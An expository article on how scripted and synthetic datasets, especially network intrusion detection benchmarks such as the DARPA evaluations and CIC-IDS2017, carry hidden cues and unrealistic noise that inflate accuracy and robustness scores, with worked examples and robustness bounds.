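# Hidden bias and unrealistic noise in synthetic datasets used to test machine-learning security

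## What synthetic test data are and what a security test on them is meant to show

Synthetic data come from a script, a formula, a simulator or a generative model rather than from recordings made in the setting of interest. Security researchers use them to measure how well machine-learning models withstand attacks and how well models detect attacks on other systems. Both kinds of test produce a score, usually a percentage, that is meant to show how the model will behave in real use.

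Network intrusion detection shows how far apart those two things can be. An intrusion detector reads records of network traffic, called flows, and raises an alarm when a flow looks like an attack. CIC-IDS2017, one of the most popular public datasets for testing these detectors, comes from a small laboratory network on which its makers scripted the attacks. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) trained four detectors, two decision-tree ensembles and two neural networks, on a corrected release of the dataset and set each to raise false alarms on about 1% of harmless flows. The detectors caught between 99.9% and 100% of test flows from known kinds of attack. Such results are ordinary for this dataset. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) lists five earlier papers with scores of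 about 99% or more on it.

Zaro then removed one family of attacks at a time from the training data (all the port scans, say, or all the botnet traffic) and tested on the missing family. Average detection fell to 76.2% for the best detector and 22.8% for the worst, although the network and the features had not changed. Zaro had originally planned to use slightly altered versions of known attacks as stand-ins for new ones, and included the missing families only as a sanity check. The altered attacks turned out to be poor stand-ins, since one neural network caught 99.9% of known attacks, 90.9% of altered ones and 25.8% of unfamiliar ones. Zaro calls the near-perfect figures "a ceiling, not an estimate of field performance". All of these numbers also come from one laboratory network, so it is unclear what the operator of a real network can conclude from them.

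### Two kinds of security, one kind of data

"Machine-learning security" here covers both attacks on a model, as when someone edits a malicious file until a malware classifier passes it, and the use of a model to detect attacks, as in an intrusion detector. The two overlap because an attacker who knows about a detector will try to fool it, and Zaro's altered attacks test this case. Both kinds of test start from inputs whose true labels the tester knows. An attack on an image classifier starts from a labelled picture, and a test of a detector starts from flows known to be harmless or hostile. If those inputs are peculiar, their peculiarities will affect the scores from both kinds of test.

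Researchers produce synthetic test data in several ways. Flood, Engelen and colleagues describe test beds in *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, where a group of virtual machines runs scripted interactions while researchers record the traffic and condense it into flow statistics. Researchers can also sample data from a formula. For example, they pick the label y = +1 or −1 with equal probability, then draw the input from a bell curve centred on +μ or −μ to match, which gives two Gaussian clusters, one per class. A third method fits a statistical model to real records and samples new ones from it. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does this with a Gaussian copula, which models each feature's distribution and the correlations between features, and notes that the quality of the source data limits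 the quality of the output. Language models write attack prompts for testing other language models. Simulated quantum systems supply states or measurement results as inputs to a classifier.

### Attacks, budgets and two accuracies

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets out a standard vocabulary for attacks on models. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input to a trained model so that the model gets it wrong. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters examples in the training data. A backdoor attack typically needs access to both the training data and later inputs. The attacker plants a trigger, a small pattern tied to a wrong label, in the training data, then adds the trigger to an input to make the model output that label.

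A success rate for any of these means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker was able to do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be to cause any mistake or a specific one, such as classifying a hostile file as harmless. Knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker has the complete model, to black-box, where the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that success rates are therefore not directly comparable across threat models.

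For evasion, the attacker's central capability is the perturbation budget ε, the largest change to an input that the test allows. The attacker must keep d(x, x′) ≤ ε, where d(x, x′) is the distance between the original input x and the altered input x′. Readers need the units to interpret ε. Zaro uses a logarithmic scale and limits the change to each feature separately, so ε = 0.05 lets the attacker multiply a typical feature (such as a packet count or a duration) by about 1.18, ε = 0.2 by about 1.9, and ε = 0.5 by about 5. Zaro keeps ε = 0.5 as a stress test because the change is too large for a realistic attacker.

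With a budget fixed, two accuracies follow for a model f:

- clean accuracy = Pr[ f(x) = y ]
- robust accuracy = Pr[ f(x′) = y for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε ]

Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the unaltered input is one of the x′. Both are probabilities over a distribution of inputs and labels, so the same model can have different accuracies on different distributions.

Nobody can try every x′, so testers run an attack and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. The standard attack on models with usable gradients is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made central in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attack computes the gradient of L with respect to the input, takes a small step α in the direction that raises the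 loss, and moves the result back inside the budget if it has strayed out:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) ]

Here Π is the step back to the nearest allowed input. The attack repeats this step, often from several random starting points, and keeps the worst input it finds. (It is called descent, although it raises the loss, because it descends on the negative of the loss.) Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images, found that the final losses clustered tightly, and conjectured that other attacks using only gradients would not do much better. The search can still miss inputs that fool the model, so a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound that a stronger attack may lower. Decision trees have no gradients to follow, so Zaro had to attack those detectors with other kinds of search.

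### Why test on data that nobody recorded

Security tests use synthetic data partly because real data are often unavailable. Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025) surveyed 89 public datasets in *Network Intrusion Datasets* and found that most contain laboratory traffic. Traffic from a working network carries addresses and message contents that its owner can't publish, and anonymising it removes material that some detectors need. Attacks are also rare in real traffic. Labelling is an even bigger problem, because experts struggle to tell which real flows were hostile and existing detectors contradict one another.

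When a script generates test data, it can also label them. *ConCap* (Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that runs each attack inside an isolated set of software containers. The attacking machine does nothing except attack, so the tool can label its traffic automatically. A single configuration file sets the bandwidth, the delay and the share of lost packets. A researcher can change one of these and rerun the attack with everything else unchanged, which is hardly possible with recorded traffic. Generating data from formulas gives even more control. With two Gaussian clusters, the tester can move the centres apart by a known amount and calculate the best achievable accuracy by hand.

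The data can still be realistic. Verkerken and colleagues compared ten network activities in their containers with the same activities on a physical network and found negligible differences, which they attributed to the usual unpredictability of networks.

However, privacy conflicts with realism. According to guidance from the UK Statistics Authority, synthetic records must differ from the originals to protect people, and outliers are difficult because an unusual record can matter greatly to the analysis but can also identify someone. In security data, the unusual records are often attacks.

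### From a test score to security in use

A test score supports a conclusion about the world only when combined with assumptions. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) expresses this as M ∧ A → I, where M is the measurement, A the assumptions and I the inference. The most modest inference is from the error on the test set to the expected error on further data from the same source. The paper lists three assumptions that are sufficient for this inference: the test data are independent of the model, the records are independent draws from a single distribution, and there are enough records.

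With a synthetic dataset, the same source is the script. A statistically flawless test on scripted traffic gives excellent knowledge of how the detector would do on more output from that script, and getting from there to an office network takes further assumptions. A claim about security takes still more, because it concerns an opponent. Call the distribution behind the dataset Q and the target distribution (the inputs, labels and attacks that the model will meet in use) P. Let S(x) be the changes to an input x that the test allows, and T(x) the changes that a real attacker could make. The test estimates how often f stays correct under S on data from Q. The operator cares about how often f stays correct under T on data from P. Five premises connect the two:

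1. The inputs in the dataset resemble the inputs in use.
2. The classes differ in the dataset for the same reasons as they differ in use.
3. The changes that the test allows the attacker are possible in practice, and they include the changes that a real attacker would make.
4. The noise in the dataset is of the kind that occurs in use.
5. The sample is large enough, and its records are independent enough of one another and of the training data.

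If all five hold, the score approximates security in use.

If the test inputs do not resemble those in use, the score is an average over the wrong situations, and the model may meet traffic for which the test gives no guidance. The proportion of attacks also matters. By the sample sizes Zaro gives, attacks make up about 27% of the test flows, so if a detector catches nearly all of them and raises false alarms on 1% of harmless flows, about 97 of every 100 alarms are correct. Goldschmidt and Chudá work through a network with one attack per hundred harmless flows, where 99% detection and the same false alarm rate produce 100 false alarms for every 99 real ones. At one attack per ten thousand, the same detector would raise about a hundred false alarms for each real one. Zhao and Hassan (2026), who ran five detectors on four datasets in *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion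 Detection Systems*, conclude that no single dataset "should be read as a proxy for deployment".

The premise about classes is easier to overlook, because a dataset can fail it even when each record looks realistic. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, give the example of a dataset in which most attacks come from one region of the network. A model can then score well by recognising a range of addresses, but it will miss attacks from anywhere else. Researchers differ in emphasis on how to build datasets. Verkerken and colleagues recommend taking harmless traffic from a public dataset and generating the attacks separately, provided that the two resemble each other. Arp and colleagues warn against mixing data from incompatible sources, since the model may learn to tell the sources apart. Combining sources therefore depends on checking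 that the harmless traffic and the attacks are similar enough.

A security test can misjudge a model if its premise about the attacker is wrong. If the test allows changes that no attacker could make, the model looks weaker than it is. An attacker can alter what its own machine sends and when, but not how the victim's machine replies, so Zaro lets the attack change only 42 of 82 features. If the test leaves out changes that an attacker could make, the model looks stronger than it is. Small changes to known attacks do not produce a new kind of attack, so high robust accuracy against those changes does not show that the model can withstand one.

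Noise, meaning random variation that nobody chose, can also make test scores too high or too low. Test data that are cleaner than real data make the model look better than it is. Wrong labels can make it look worse. If 5% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect detector scores 95%. Probably the worst mistake is to treat random noise as a substitute for an attacker. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, while an attacker who searches for it may find it directly.

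The premise that the sample is large enough is often hard to meet for scripted attacks. Zaro's test set has 32 flows of web attacks. If a detector's true detection rate on them were 90%, chance alone would move the measured rate by about ten percentage points either way. Large counts can also mislead because, as Campos explains, a single attack campaign generates many closely related flows. For n flows in campaigns of m flows each, with correlation ρ between flows of the same campaign, the sample carries about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent flows. At ρ = 0.5, five thousand flows from five campaigns carry about as much information as ten independent flows. If the tester splits the flows at random, parts of the same campaign land in both training and test data, so the model gets credit for recognising attacks it has already seen.

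Satisfying one premise well does not make up for failing another. For example, if a script leaves a telltale cue in the traffic it generates, testing on ten million of its flows gives a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Researchers routinely break conditions of this sort. Arp and colleagues found at least three of ten common pitfalls in each of 30 papers from leading security conferences, and *Chasing Shadows* (2025) reports at least one of nine pitfalls in each of 72 papers on language models and security.

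Some conclusions need less support. One is merely that model A is more secure than model B. For image recognition, Freiesleben and Zezulka find that such rankings tend to survive a change of dataset even when the scores drop sharply. It's less clear that this carries over to security, since Zaro's robustness scores and unfamiliar-attack scores agreed at most on a coarse ranking of the four detectors. Another is that a model has a particular weakness. Carlini and colleagues argue that a model that fails against small, artificial changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too, although passing such a test is not informative. Their argument is persuasive for images, where an attacker can often set the pixels directly, but for network traffic it holds only if an attacker could actually send the altered traffic that broke the model.

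## Hidden bias: cues left by the way the data were made

A script that generates network traffic leaves traces in it, such as the addresses it uses or the hours at which it runs. These traces do little harm if benign traffic has them too, but if only the attacks have them, a model can use them to predict the label.

An exact definition has to compare the dataset with the target distribution. As before, Q is the distribution behind the dataset and P is the target distribution. Let a be a feature of the input, such as the time of day or the length of a reply, and let y be 1 for an attack and 0 for harmless traffic. For each value of a there are two ratios:

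- dataset ratio = Q(a | y = 1) / Q(a | y = 0)
- target ratio = P(a | y = 1) / P(a | y = 0)

Each ratio compares how often the value occurs among attacks with how often it occurs among harmless inputs. A ratio of 1 means the value provides no information about the label. A dataset has a hidden bias in a when its makers' choices cause the dataset ratio to differ from the target ratio. (The ratios can also diverge because attackers change their methods, but that is a real change, not an artefact.) The bias stays hidden because the same script produces the training and test data, so the cue works equally well on both.

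Suppose that 90% of scripted attacks carry some value c and that no harmless flow does. A detector that flags every flow carrying c catches 90% of attacks with no false alarms. On a real network where 30% of attacks and 30% of harmless flows carry c, the same detector flags 30% of each, which is no better than flagging flows at random.

### Imbalance, wrong labels and poisoning

Class imbalance is a separate problem from cues. Both ratios compare distributions within a class, so they do not depend on how many attacks the dataset contains. According to Flood and colleagues, only 0.00013% of the traffic in Bot-IoT, a dataset of attacks on household devices, is harmless. A detector that always raised an alarm would be right more than 99.999% of the time, which makes accuracy a useless measure. A tester can fix this by reweighting the classes, but reweighting does not remove cues.

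Wrong labels are harder to separate from hidden bias. Random labelling errors lower scores without creating a cue, but a script that mislabels every flow of a certain kind makes that kind a cue. In the denial-of-service class of ToN-IoT, another device dataset, Flood and colleagues found that 55% of the working flows were DNS requests, which machines use to look up website addresses. A model trained on those labels may learn to classify address lookups as hostile.

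Hidden bias probably most resembles a backdoor attack, except that nobody planted the trigger. An attacker who identifies the cue can still exploit it by leaving it out of the hostile traffic. Social bias, where a model treats groups of people unequally, is a separate subject.

### The DARPA evaluations

An early case comes from two evaluations that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran in 1998 and 1999 for DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) describes the second, in which the laboratory imitated a small government site and launched more than 200 attacks of 58 types against it.

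McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, objected that the laboratory had published no evidence that its harmless traffic would cause false alarms at the rate real traffic does. Real networks carry many malformed but innocent packets, which McHugh calls "crud", and he found no sign that the simulation included any. On four days he checked, the simulated traffic averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits per second, compared with about 500 for one university building with some 100 workstations. The attacks also concentrated on a handful of machines, so anyone who set a detector to watch only those could have reduced its false alarms, though McHugh did not accuse anyone of doing so. He accepted that artificial experiments are normal, but argued that the experimenter has to show that the artificiality did not change the result. He could not say whether it had changed the result here.

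Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, showed that the way the data were made had left cues a detector could exploit. They wrote a detector that "could not possibly work". It looks at a single byte of each packet that opens a connection, records the values that occur in attack-free training traffic, and raises an alarm at any new value. Using only the third byte of the sender's address, it detected 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms. The best four systems in the original evaluation had detected between 40% and 55%.

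Attacks could also be distinguished by the time-to-live field, a counter that each router lowers by one so that lost packets eventually expire. Hostile packets had a value one lower than background packets. Mahoney and Chan attributed this to the laboratory generating attacks and background traffic on different physical machines, even when the packets carried the same address. Seven unrelated attacks had time-to-live values of 253 or 126, which never occurred in the training traffic.

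Mahoney and Chan recorded traffic at a university department's server and compared it with the simulation to find out how unusual such values were in real traffic.

| Number of different values seen | DARPA simulation | University server |
|---|---|---|
| Time-to-live | 9 | 177 |
| Addresses of outside clients | 29 | 24,924 |
| TCP window size | 7 | 523 |
| Browser or program identifiers in web requests | 5 | 807 |

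The university sample was larger, which explains some of the gap, but new values also kept appearing in it for longer. Half of the simulated client addresses appeared in the first 0.1% of the traffic, while 53% of the real ones first appeared in the second half. An anomaly detector treats a new value as suspicious, so it does well on traffic where new values have almost stopped appearing.

The cues fail on a real network. Some attacks would no longer stand out, because a time-to-live of 126 is not unusual there. Others would still have the cue, but it would not distinguish them from normal traffic. An attack on a public web server may well come from an address the server has never seen, but so do thousands of ordinary visits.

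Mahoney and Chan then mixed the real traffic into the simulation, keeping the simulated attacks. The detector that had caught 79 attacks caught none. LERAD, a serious detector they had developed that learns rules from traffic, fell from 87 detections to 30. They judged a detection plausible if the feature behind the alarm had something to do with the attack. By that standard, mixing cut LERAD's plausible detections from 49 to 25 and its implausible ones from 38 to 5. LERAD discards any rule that causes false alarms in a validation period, and with real traffic added it discarded about half its rules.

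The finding also counted against Mahoney and Chan's own earlier work. In 2001 they reported in *PHAD* that their detector had found 72 of 201 attacks from packet headers alone. By 2003 they attributed many of those detections to the time-to-live artefact and had stopped using that field. These detectors were trained without labelled attacks, so a hidden bias can affect results even when a model does not learn from labels, as long as the cue correlates with the labels in the test data.

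### Six faults in seven newer datasets

Flood and colleagues left datasets derived from the DARPA data out of their 2024 audit because those datasets' faults were well known. They examined seven later, heavily cited datasets: ISCX 2012, CTU-13, UNSW-NB15, CIC-IDS2017, its successor CSE-CIC-IDS2018, ToN-IoT and Bot-IoT. Together these contain more than 65 classes of attack. The auditors grouped the flows in each class by destination port and by the number of bytes sent each way. Then they took an example from each group, found its packets in the original recording and worked out what the attacker was doing. They describe six recurring faults and give a heuristic for estimating how bad each one is.

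*Poor data diversity* arises when an attack tool runs over and over with the same settings. About 80% of the reconnaissance class in UNSW-NB15 uses a single protocol, with very little variation between flows. The heuristic sorts the flows of a class into clusters, draws random pairs from each cluster and computes the cosine similarity of each pair:

cos(A, B) = A·B / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

Here A and B are the two flows' lists of feature values, and identical flows score 1. The average, weighted by cluster size, was 0.98 for DoS Hulk, a class of web-server floods in CIC-IDS2017. It dropped to 0.89 when Flood and colleagues generated their own floods with 60 combinations of bandwidth and page size, which supports the idea that fixed settings made the original flows so similar. But the measure is crude, because cosine similarity depends only on the proportions between features, so a flow with every value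 doubled counts as a perfect match.

*Traffic collapse* is an extreme form of repetition, in which an attack fails and leaves almost nothing to record. The password-guessing attack on a file server in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 ran against a closed port. The heuristic for detecting collapse counts the pairs in the most repetitive cluster that have a similarity above 0.95, and for this class every pair did. A detector could reasonably flag failed attacks, but a random split of such data fills the test set with near-copies of training flows. Flood and colleagues reviewed 38 papers that use these datasets, mostly from leading conferences, and found no sign in any of them that the researchers knew some of the attacks in their data had failed.

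*Highly dependent features* come closest to the definition of hidden bias because they separate the classes for reasons unrelated to how the attack works. Time-to-live is again an example in UNSW-NB15, where it appears to reveal a machine's operating system. In at least one class, the attacked machines ran a different mix of operating systems from the machines that received harmless traffic. Time-to-live and protocol together separate attacks from harmless flows with 98% accuracy, which also makes evasion on this dataset trivial. The heuristic for finding these features trains a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) on one feature at a time and reports the best F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of attacks caught). Many classes scored 1.0 or just below.

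A high score alone does not prove that a feature is an artefact, since some attacks really do have one distinctive trait. DoS Hulk provides stronger evidence. In CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the size of the first TCP window identifies this attack almost perfectly, but in CIC-IDS2017, a random forest using the same feature identifies none of the attack's flows. If the window size reflected a real property of the attack, it would probably help identify the attack in both datasets.

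*Artificial diversity* makes a task look harder than it is. More than 34% of packets in Bot-IoT and 15% in CIC-IDS2017 are retransmitted, while the rate in ordinary traffic rarely exceeds 3%. Retransmissions and broken connections make otherwise identical flows differ, so classifiers reach 99.7% instead of 100%, and a researcher may conclude that closing the gap requires a more complex model. The check for this compares the rate of dropped and retransmitted packets with published norms, and is the only one of the six that needs the original packets.

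The remaining faults concern labels. The first is *wrong labels*. CSE-CIC-IDS2018, for example, labels whole stages of its infiltration attack as harmless. The heuristic for this fault is the share of a class's flows whose four nearest neighbours mostly carry another label, with ties counted as errors. It was 65% for the infiltration class. A class that is merely difficult to classify would also score high, so the auditors checked by hand. The second fault, *unclear ground truth*, means that a class contains background activity for no stated reason. Its heuristic is the share of flows sent to any of 14 ports that ordinary background services use. It was 98% for the "Generic" class of UNSW-NB15, which consists mostly of DNS traffic. The same port list wrongly flagged about a fifth of CTU-13, where malicious programs do use DNS.

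For comparison, Flood and colleagues ran the four heuristics that aren't specific to networks on a collection of mostly real datasets for anomaly detection. Per class, the network datasets triggered warnings three times as often. The comparison datasets cover subjects such as thyroid disease and handwritten digits, so some of the difference may be due to subject matter rather than synthetic origin.

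### One web page and a neural network

LUCID, a neural network that detects denial-of-service floods, is the clearest example of how such faults affect a published result. It reads ten features from each of the first ten packets of a flow, 100 numbers in all, because its developers assumed that packet-by-packet detail helps. They tested it on CIC-IDS2017 and two related datasets.

In CIC-IDS2017, every denial-of-service attack requests the same web page, the default page of the Apache web server, so the server sends back nearly the same number of bytes each time. Flood and colleagues found that 97% of the attacks' total reply sizes were within 1% of 11,595 bytes, after setting aside errors in the flow records, and that no harmless flow had a reply size in that range. A rule that flags replies between about 11,479 and 11,711 bytes would therefore catch nearly all the attacks without a false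 alarm, but it would miss any attack that requested a page of a different size.

They then trained a random forest on three numbers per flow: total TCP size, total packet size and duration. It matched LUCID's accuracy of 0.997. Most of both models' errors were on failed connection attempts. With those removed, the random forest classified every flow correctly.

Flood and colleagues do not conclude that LUCID is a bad detector. Its extra detail might help on traffic with varied pages and network conditions, but this dataset cannot show whether it would. They call the six faults they identify "smells", a software engineering term for signs of possible trouble, and stress that using a faulty dataset does not by itself invalidate a result. Some uses are unaffected. For example, researchers can use CIC-IDS2017 to study hidden communication channels, because it doesn't matter for that work what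 the dataset's attacks look like.

Two other re-runs by Flood and colleagues support this in different ways. One tested a method for adapting a detector to a rarely seen attack on UNSW-NB15. On the original data, the method reached 88.0%, against 84.8% for a plain network with long training. After they removed overlapping attack flows and suspicious features, the plain network was slightly ahead, at 84.4% to 83.5%. The faults had affected the ranking of the two methods as well as their scores.

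The other re-run tested CADE, which is meant to recognise kinds of attack absent from its training data. Its developers had included the time of each flow as a feature, although the attacks in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 fall within narrow time windows. Without the time, CADE's F1 score on the infiltration attack dropped from 0.9999 to 0.0537. On a corrected version of the dataset, also without the time, it scored 0.9964 on infiltration but 0 on password guessing. CADE's performance therefore depends on the attack, which the original experiment could not have shown.

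### Flow construction and labels in CIC-IDS2017

Some cues enter the data after recording, when software groups packets into flows. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021) traced one to CICFlowMeter, the program that produced the flow records of CIC-IDS2017. A TCP connection ends when both sides have sent a closing packet, but the program closed the flow at the first one. The few remaining packets became a separate flow with the same label as the original. These leftovers made up 25.9% of the dataset. They contain no attack, but their details vary with the tool that sent the packets, and a random forest learned to distinguish the leftovers of different classes.

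The labels were also a problem. The dataset's makers labelled a flow as an attack if it ran between the attacker's and the victim's addresses during the attack's time window, whatever it contained. Infected machines tried to reach the botnet's controller, which rejected two of every three connections, but the rejected connections were still labelled as botnet traffic. Most flows in the class for cross-site scripting, an attack that plants code in a web page, carried no data from the attacker. When Engelen and colleagues repaired the flows and kept only those with some content, the class shrank from 652 flows to 27. They also found that the DoS Hulk tool asked the server to close each connection when it was supposed to hold it open, so the attack could not work as intended.

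Scores on the smaller classes changed a lot after the repairs, with F1 rising from 0.60 to 0.99 for botnet traffic and from 0.18 to 0.79 for cross-site scripting (on a tiny test set). The average over the whole dataset stayed at 0.99 because harmless traffic and a few large attack classes dominate it.

In the original data, the classifier had learned to identify botnet traffic by recognising rejected connections, which has little to do with botnets. Engelen and colleagues counted these empty flows as harmless in the repaired data, and the absence of a rejection became an important sign of botnet traffic. They present the near-perfect score as an improvement, and the labels are certainly better, but moving rejected connections from one class to the other can also reverse a cue without removing it.

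In *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) reported many more errors in the attacks, features, documentation and labels of both CIC-IDS2017 and its 2018 successor. They rebuilt the data and published their labelling rules. Such corrections help, but they cannot add variety that the attacker's scripts never produced. The repaired data of Engelen and colleagues contain 159,023 port-scan flows. Zaro started from a corrected release, removed exact duplicates and flows with conflicting labels, and had 7,695 port-scan flows left.

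### Newer datasets

Recent surveys do not suggest that dataset makers have solved these problems. Goldschmidt and Chudá, whose 2025 survey covers 89 datasets published up to 2023, note that labelling by address and time is still the usual method and invites errors. They also found wrong timestamps, undocumented gaps in recordings and features that are always zero. Most of the datasets had no discussion of their limitations. *SoK*, a 2026 audit of 13 public datasets of encrypted traffic, traced misleading scores to overly strict filtering and to flows inheriting labels that are too coarse.

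Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, examined a recent dataset closely. CyberFlowIoT-GICAP contains 3.6 million flows from a network of connected devices. Leaving aside one attack that works by rerouting other machines' traffic, 99.5% of attack flows come from a single machine. Each kind of attack also has its own stretch of the calendar. Roy and Minu trained four models on features that describe only how a flow behaves, then added the timestamps. The score is an average of the F1 for attacks and the F1 for harmless traffic, on recordings kept out of training:

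| Model | Behaviour only | With timestamps |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted decision trees) | 92.58% | 99.28% |
| Random forest | 92.59% | 97.37% |
| Neural network | 92.55% | 84.07% |
| Linear model | 90.62% | 90.62% |

A decision tree can treat flows inside a time interval differently from those outside it, so it can use this cue. A linear model can only score later flows higher or lower, which doesn't help when attack periods and quiet periods alternate. The scores without timestamps varied by about eight percentage points between runs, so the exact gain is uncertain.

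The single attacking machine mattered much less. LightGBM scored 88.36% with addresses, ports and protocol details included, and removing the addresses barely changed that (88.07%). Removing the ports and protocol details as well raised the score to 92.58%. A tester who finds an obvious cue in the data therefore cannot assume that a given model relies on it heavily, and a less obvious cue may do more damage.

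Similar doubts apply to detectors that use records of program and file activity on a computer. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes simple models that match or beat complex ones on many such datasets, and notes that this alone does not show whether the models or the datasets are responsible.

Some researchers now screen for cues before they begin their experiments. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026), a study of detectors that update themselves, removed identifiers and label-derived columns from three older datasets, then checked that no single remaining feature separated the classes with an AUC above about 0.81. AUC is the chance that a random attack has a higher value of the feature than a random harmless flow, so 0.5 means no separation and 1 means complete separation. The check catches features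 that are consistently higher or lower in attacks. It can miss attacks that cluster in a narrow band in the middle of the range, such as attack replies of about 11,595 bytes when harmless replies are both smaller and larger.

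## Why measured robustness depends on the data distribution

Hidden bias in a dataset can make a model look hard to attack as well as accurate. Robust accuracy depends on both the model and the data distribution, so the same model under the same attack with the same budget can score almost 100% on one dataset and well under 50% on another.

### A worked example

An example with two features shows this. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The real feature, x₁, is normally distributed with mean y and variance 1, both in the dataset and in use. The artefact, x₂, is normally distributed with mean 5y and variance 1 in the dataset, but only because of how the script generates it. In use, its mean is 0 for both classes. The classifier predicts the sign of x₁ + 5x₂. These weights are the best possible for the synthetic data, so sound training would produce weights close to them.

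The classifier is right when the margin M = y(x₁ + 5x₂) is positive. The margin follows a bell curve with standard deviation √(1² + 5²) = √26, or about 5.10. Suppose the attacker may move each feature by up to ε = 0.5. The best attack moves both features against the label, which lowers the margin of every input by 0.5 × (1 + 5) = 3. If m is the mean margin and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, then

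- clean accuracy = Φ(m / √26)
- robust accuracy = Φ((m − 3) / √26)

On the synthetic data, m = 1 × 1 + 5 × 5 = 26. Clean accuracy is Φ(5.10) and robust accuracy is Φ(4.51), so the classifier makes about three errors per million inputs under attack. In use, the artefact adds nothing to the mean margin, so m = 1, but its random variation still affects the margin with a weight of 5. Clean accuracy falls to Φ(0.20) and robust accuracy to Φ(−0.39). The table compares this classifier with one that ignores the artefact.

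| Weights on real feature and artefact | Synthetic data: clean | Synthetic data: robust | In use: clean | In use: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 57.8% | 34.7% |
| 1 and 0 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 84.1% | 69.1% |

An attacker who can set the artefact freely does far better. Setting it to −5y, the typical value for the opposite class, changes the mean margin to 1 − 25 = −24. The classifier is then right only if the real feature is 24 standard deviations above its mean, which in practice never happens. The reply size that identified web floods in CIC-IDS2017 is a feature of this kind.

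The synthetic test misses this weakness because the artefact's class means are 10 apart but the budget is only 0.5. A bigger artefact would make the classifier look even more secure.

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, produced the same effect with real images. They slightly raised one colour channel in every picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, making most pictures in five classes redder and most in the other five greener. They then attacked the trained networks on test pictures tinted the same way. Accuracy under attack rose as the tint matched the class more reliably, and it rose by up to four times as much as clean accuracy did.

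### A bound on how far robustness can move

If synthetic data are close enough to real data, robustness has to carry over. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of this that holds for any classifier. It defines average robustness, R, as the average distance from an input to the nearest point that the model misclassifies, counting the distance as 0 if the model already gets the input wrong.

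The proof starts from two inputs, x and x″, with the same label. Let r(x) be the distance from x to the nearest misclassified point. One way to get from x to a misclassified point is to go to x″ first and then take the shortest route from there, so

r(x) ≤ d(x, x″) + r(x″)

The same holds with x and x″ swapped. The distance to the nearest error therefore changes no faster than the input moves.

Next, pair every synthetic sample with a sample of the same class from the target distribution. Averaging the inequality over all pairs shows that average robustness on the two distributions differs by at most the average distance within a pair. This is true of any pairing, including the one with the shortest average distance. That shortest average is the Wasserstein distance, and taking it class by class gives

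|R(f, Q) − R(f, P)| ≤ W(Q, P)

where Q is the distribution behind the dataset and P the target distribution, as before. The two distributions need equal class shares, since otherwise some samples would have no partner of their own class.

In the worked example, moving both features by t lowers the margin by 6t, so a correctly classified input with margin M is M/6 away from an error. Average robustness is 26/6 ≈ 4.33 on the synthetic data and about 0.43 on the data seen in use. Turning one distribution into the other requires moving the artefact by 5 in every sample, so W = 5. The two averages differ by 3.90, which is within the bound.

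But the bound would not have helped a tester who had only the synthetic data. With a synthetic average of 4.33 and a distance of 5, the average robustness in use could be anywhere from 0 to 9.33, and 0 would mean that the model has no protection. The distance between the two datasets is ten times the distance the attacker is allowed to move an input.

Average robustness also differs from robust accuracy, since a few very safe inputs can hold up the average. A similar argument gives a bound on accuracy. An input in use can fail at budget ε only if its synthetic partner fails at a larger budget ε + t, or if the two lie more than t apart. No more than a share W/t of pairs can be that far apart, so for any t > 0

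robust accuracy on P at ε ≥ robust accuracy on Q at (ε + t) − W/t

If W were 0.01 in the example, choosing t = 0.5 would guarantee a robust accuracy of about 98% in use. With W = 5, t has to exceed 5 before the last term drops below 100%. The classifier withstands attacks that large on fewer than 9% of synthetic inputs, so the guarantee is below zero for every t. The bound is useful only when the distance between the datasets is small compared with the size of the attacks the model has withstood.

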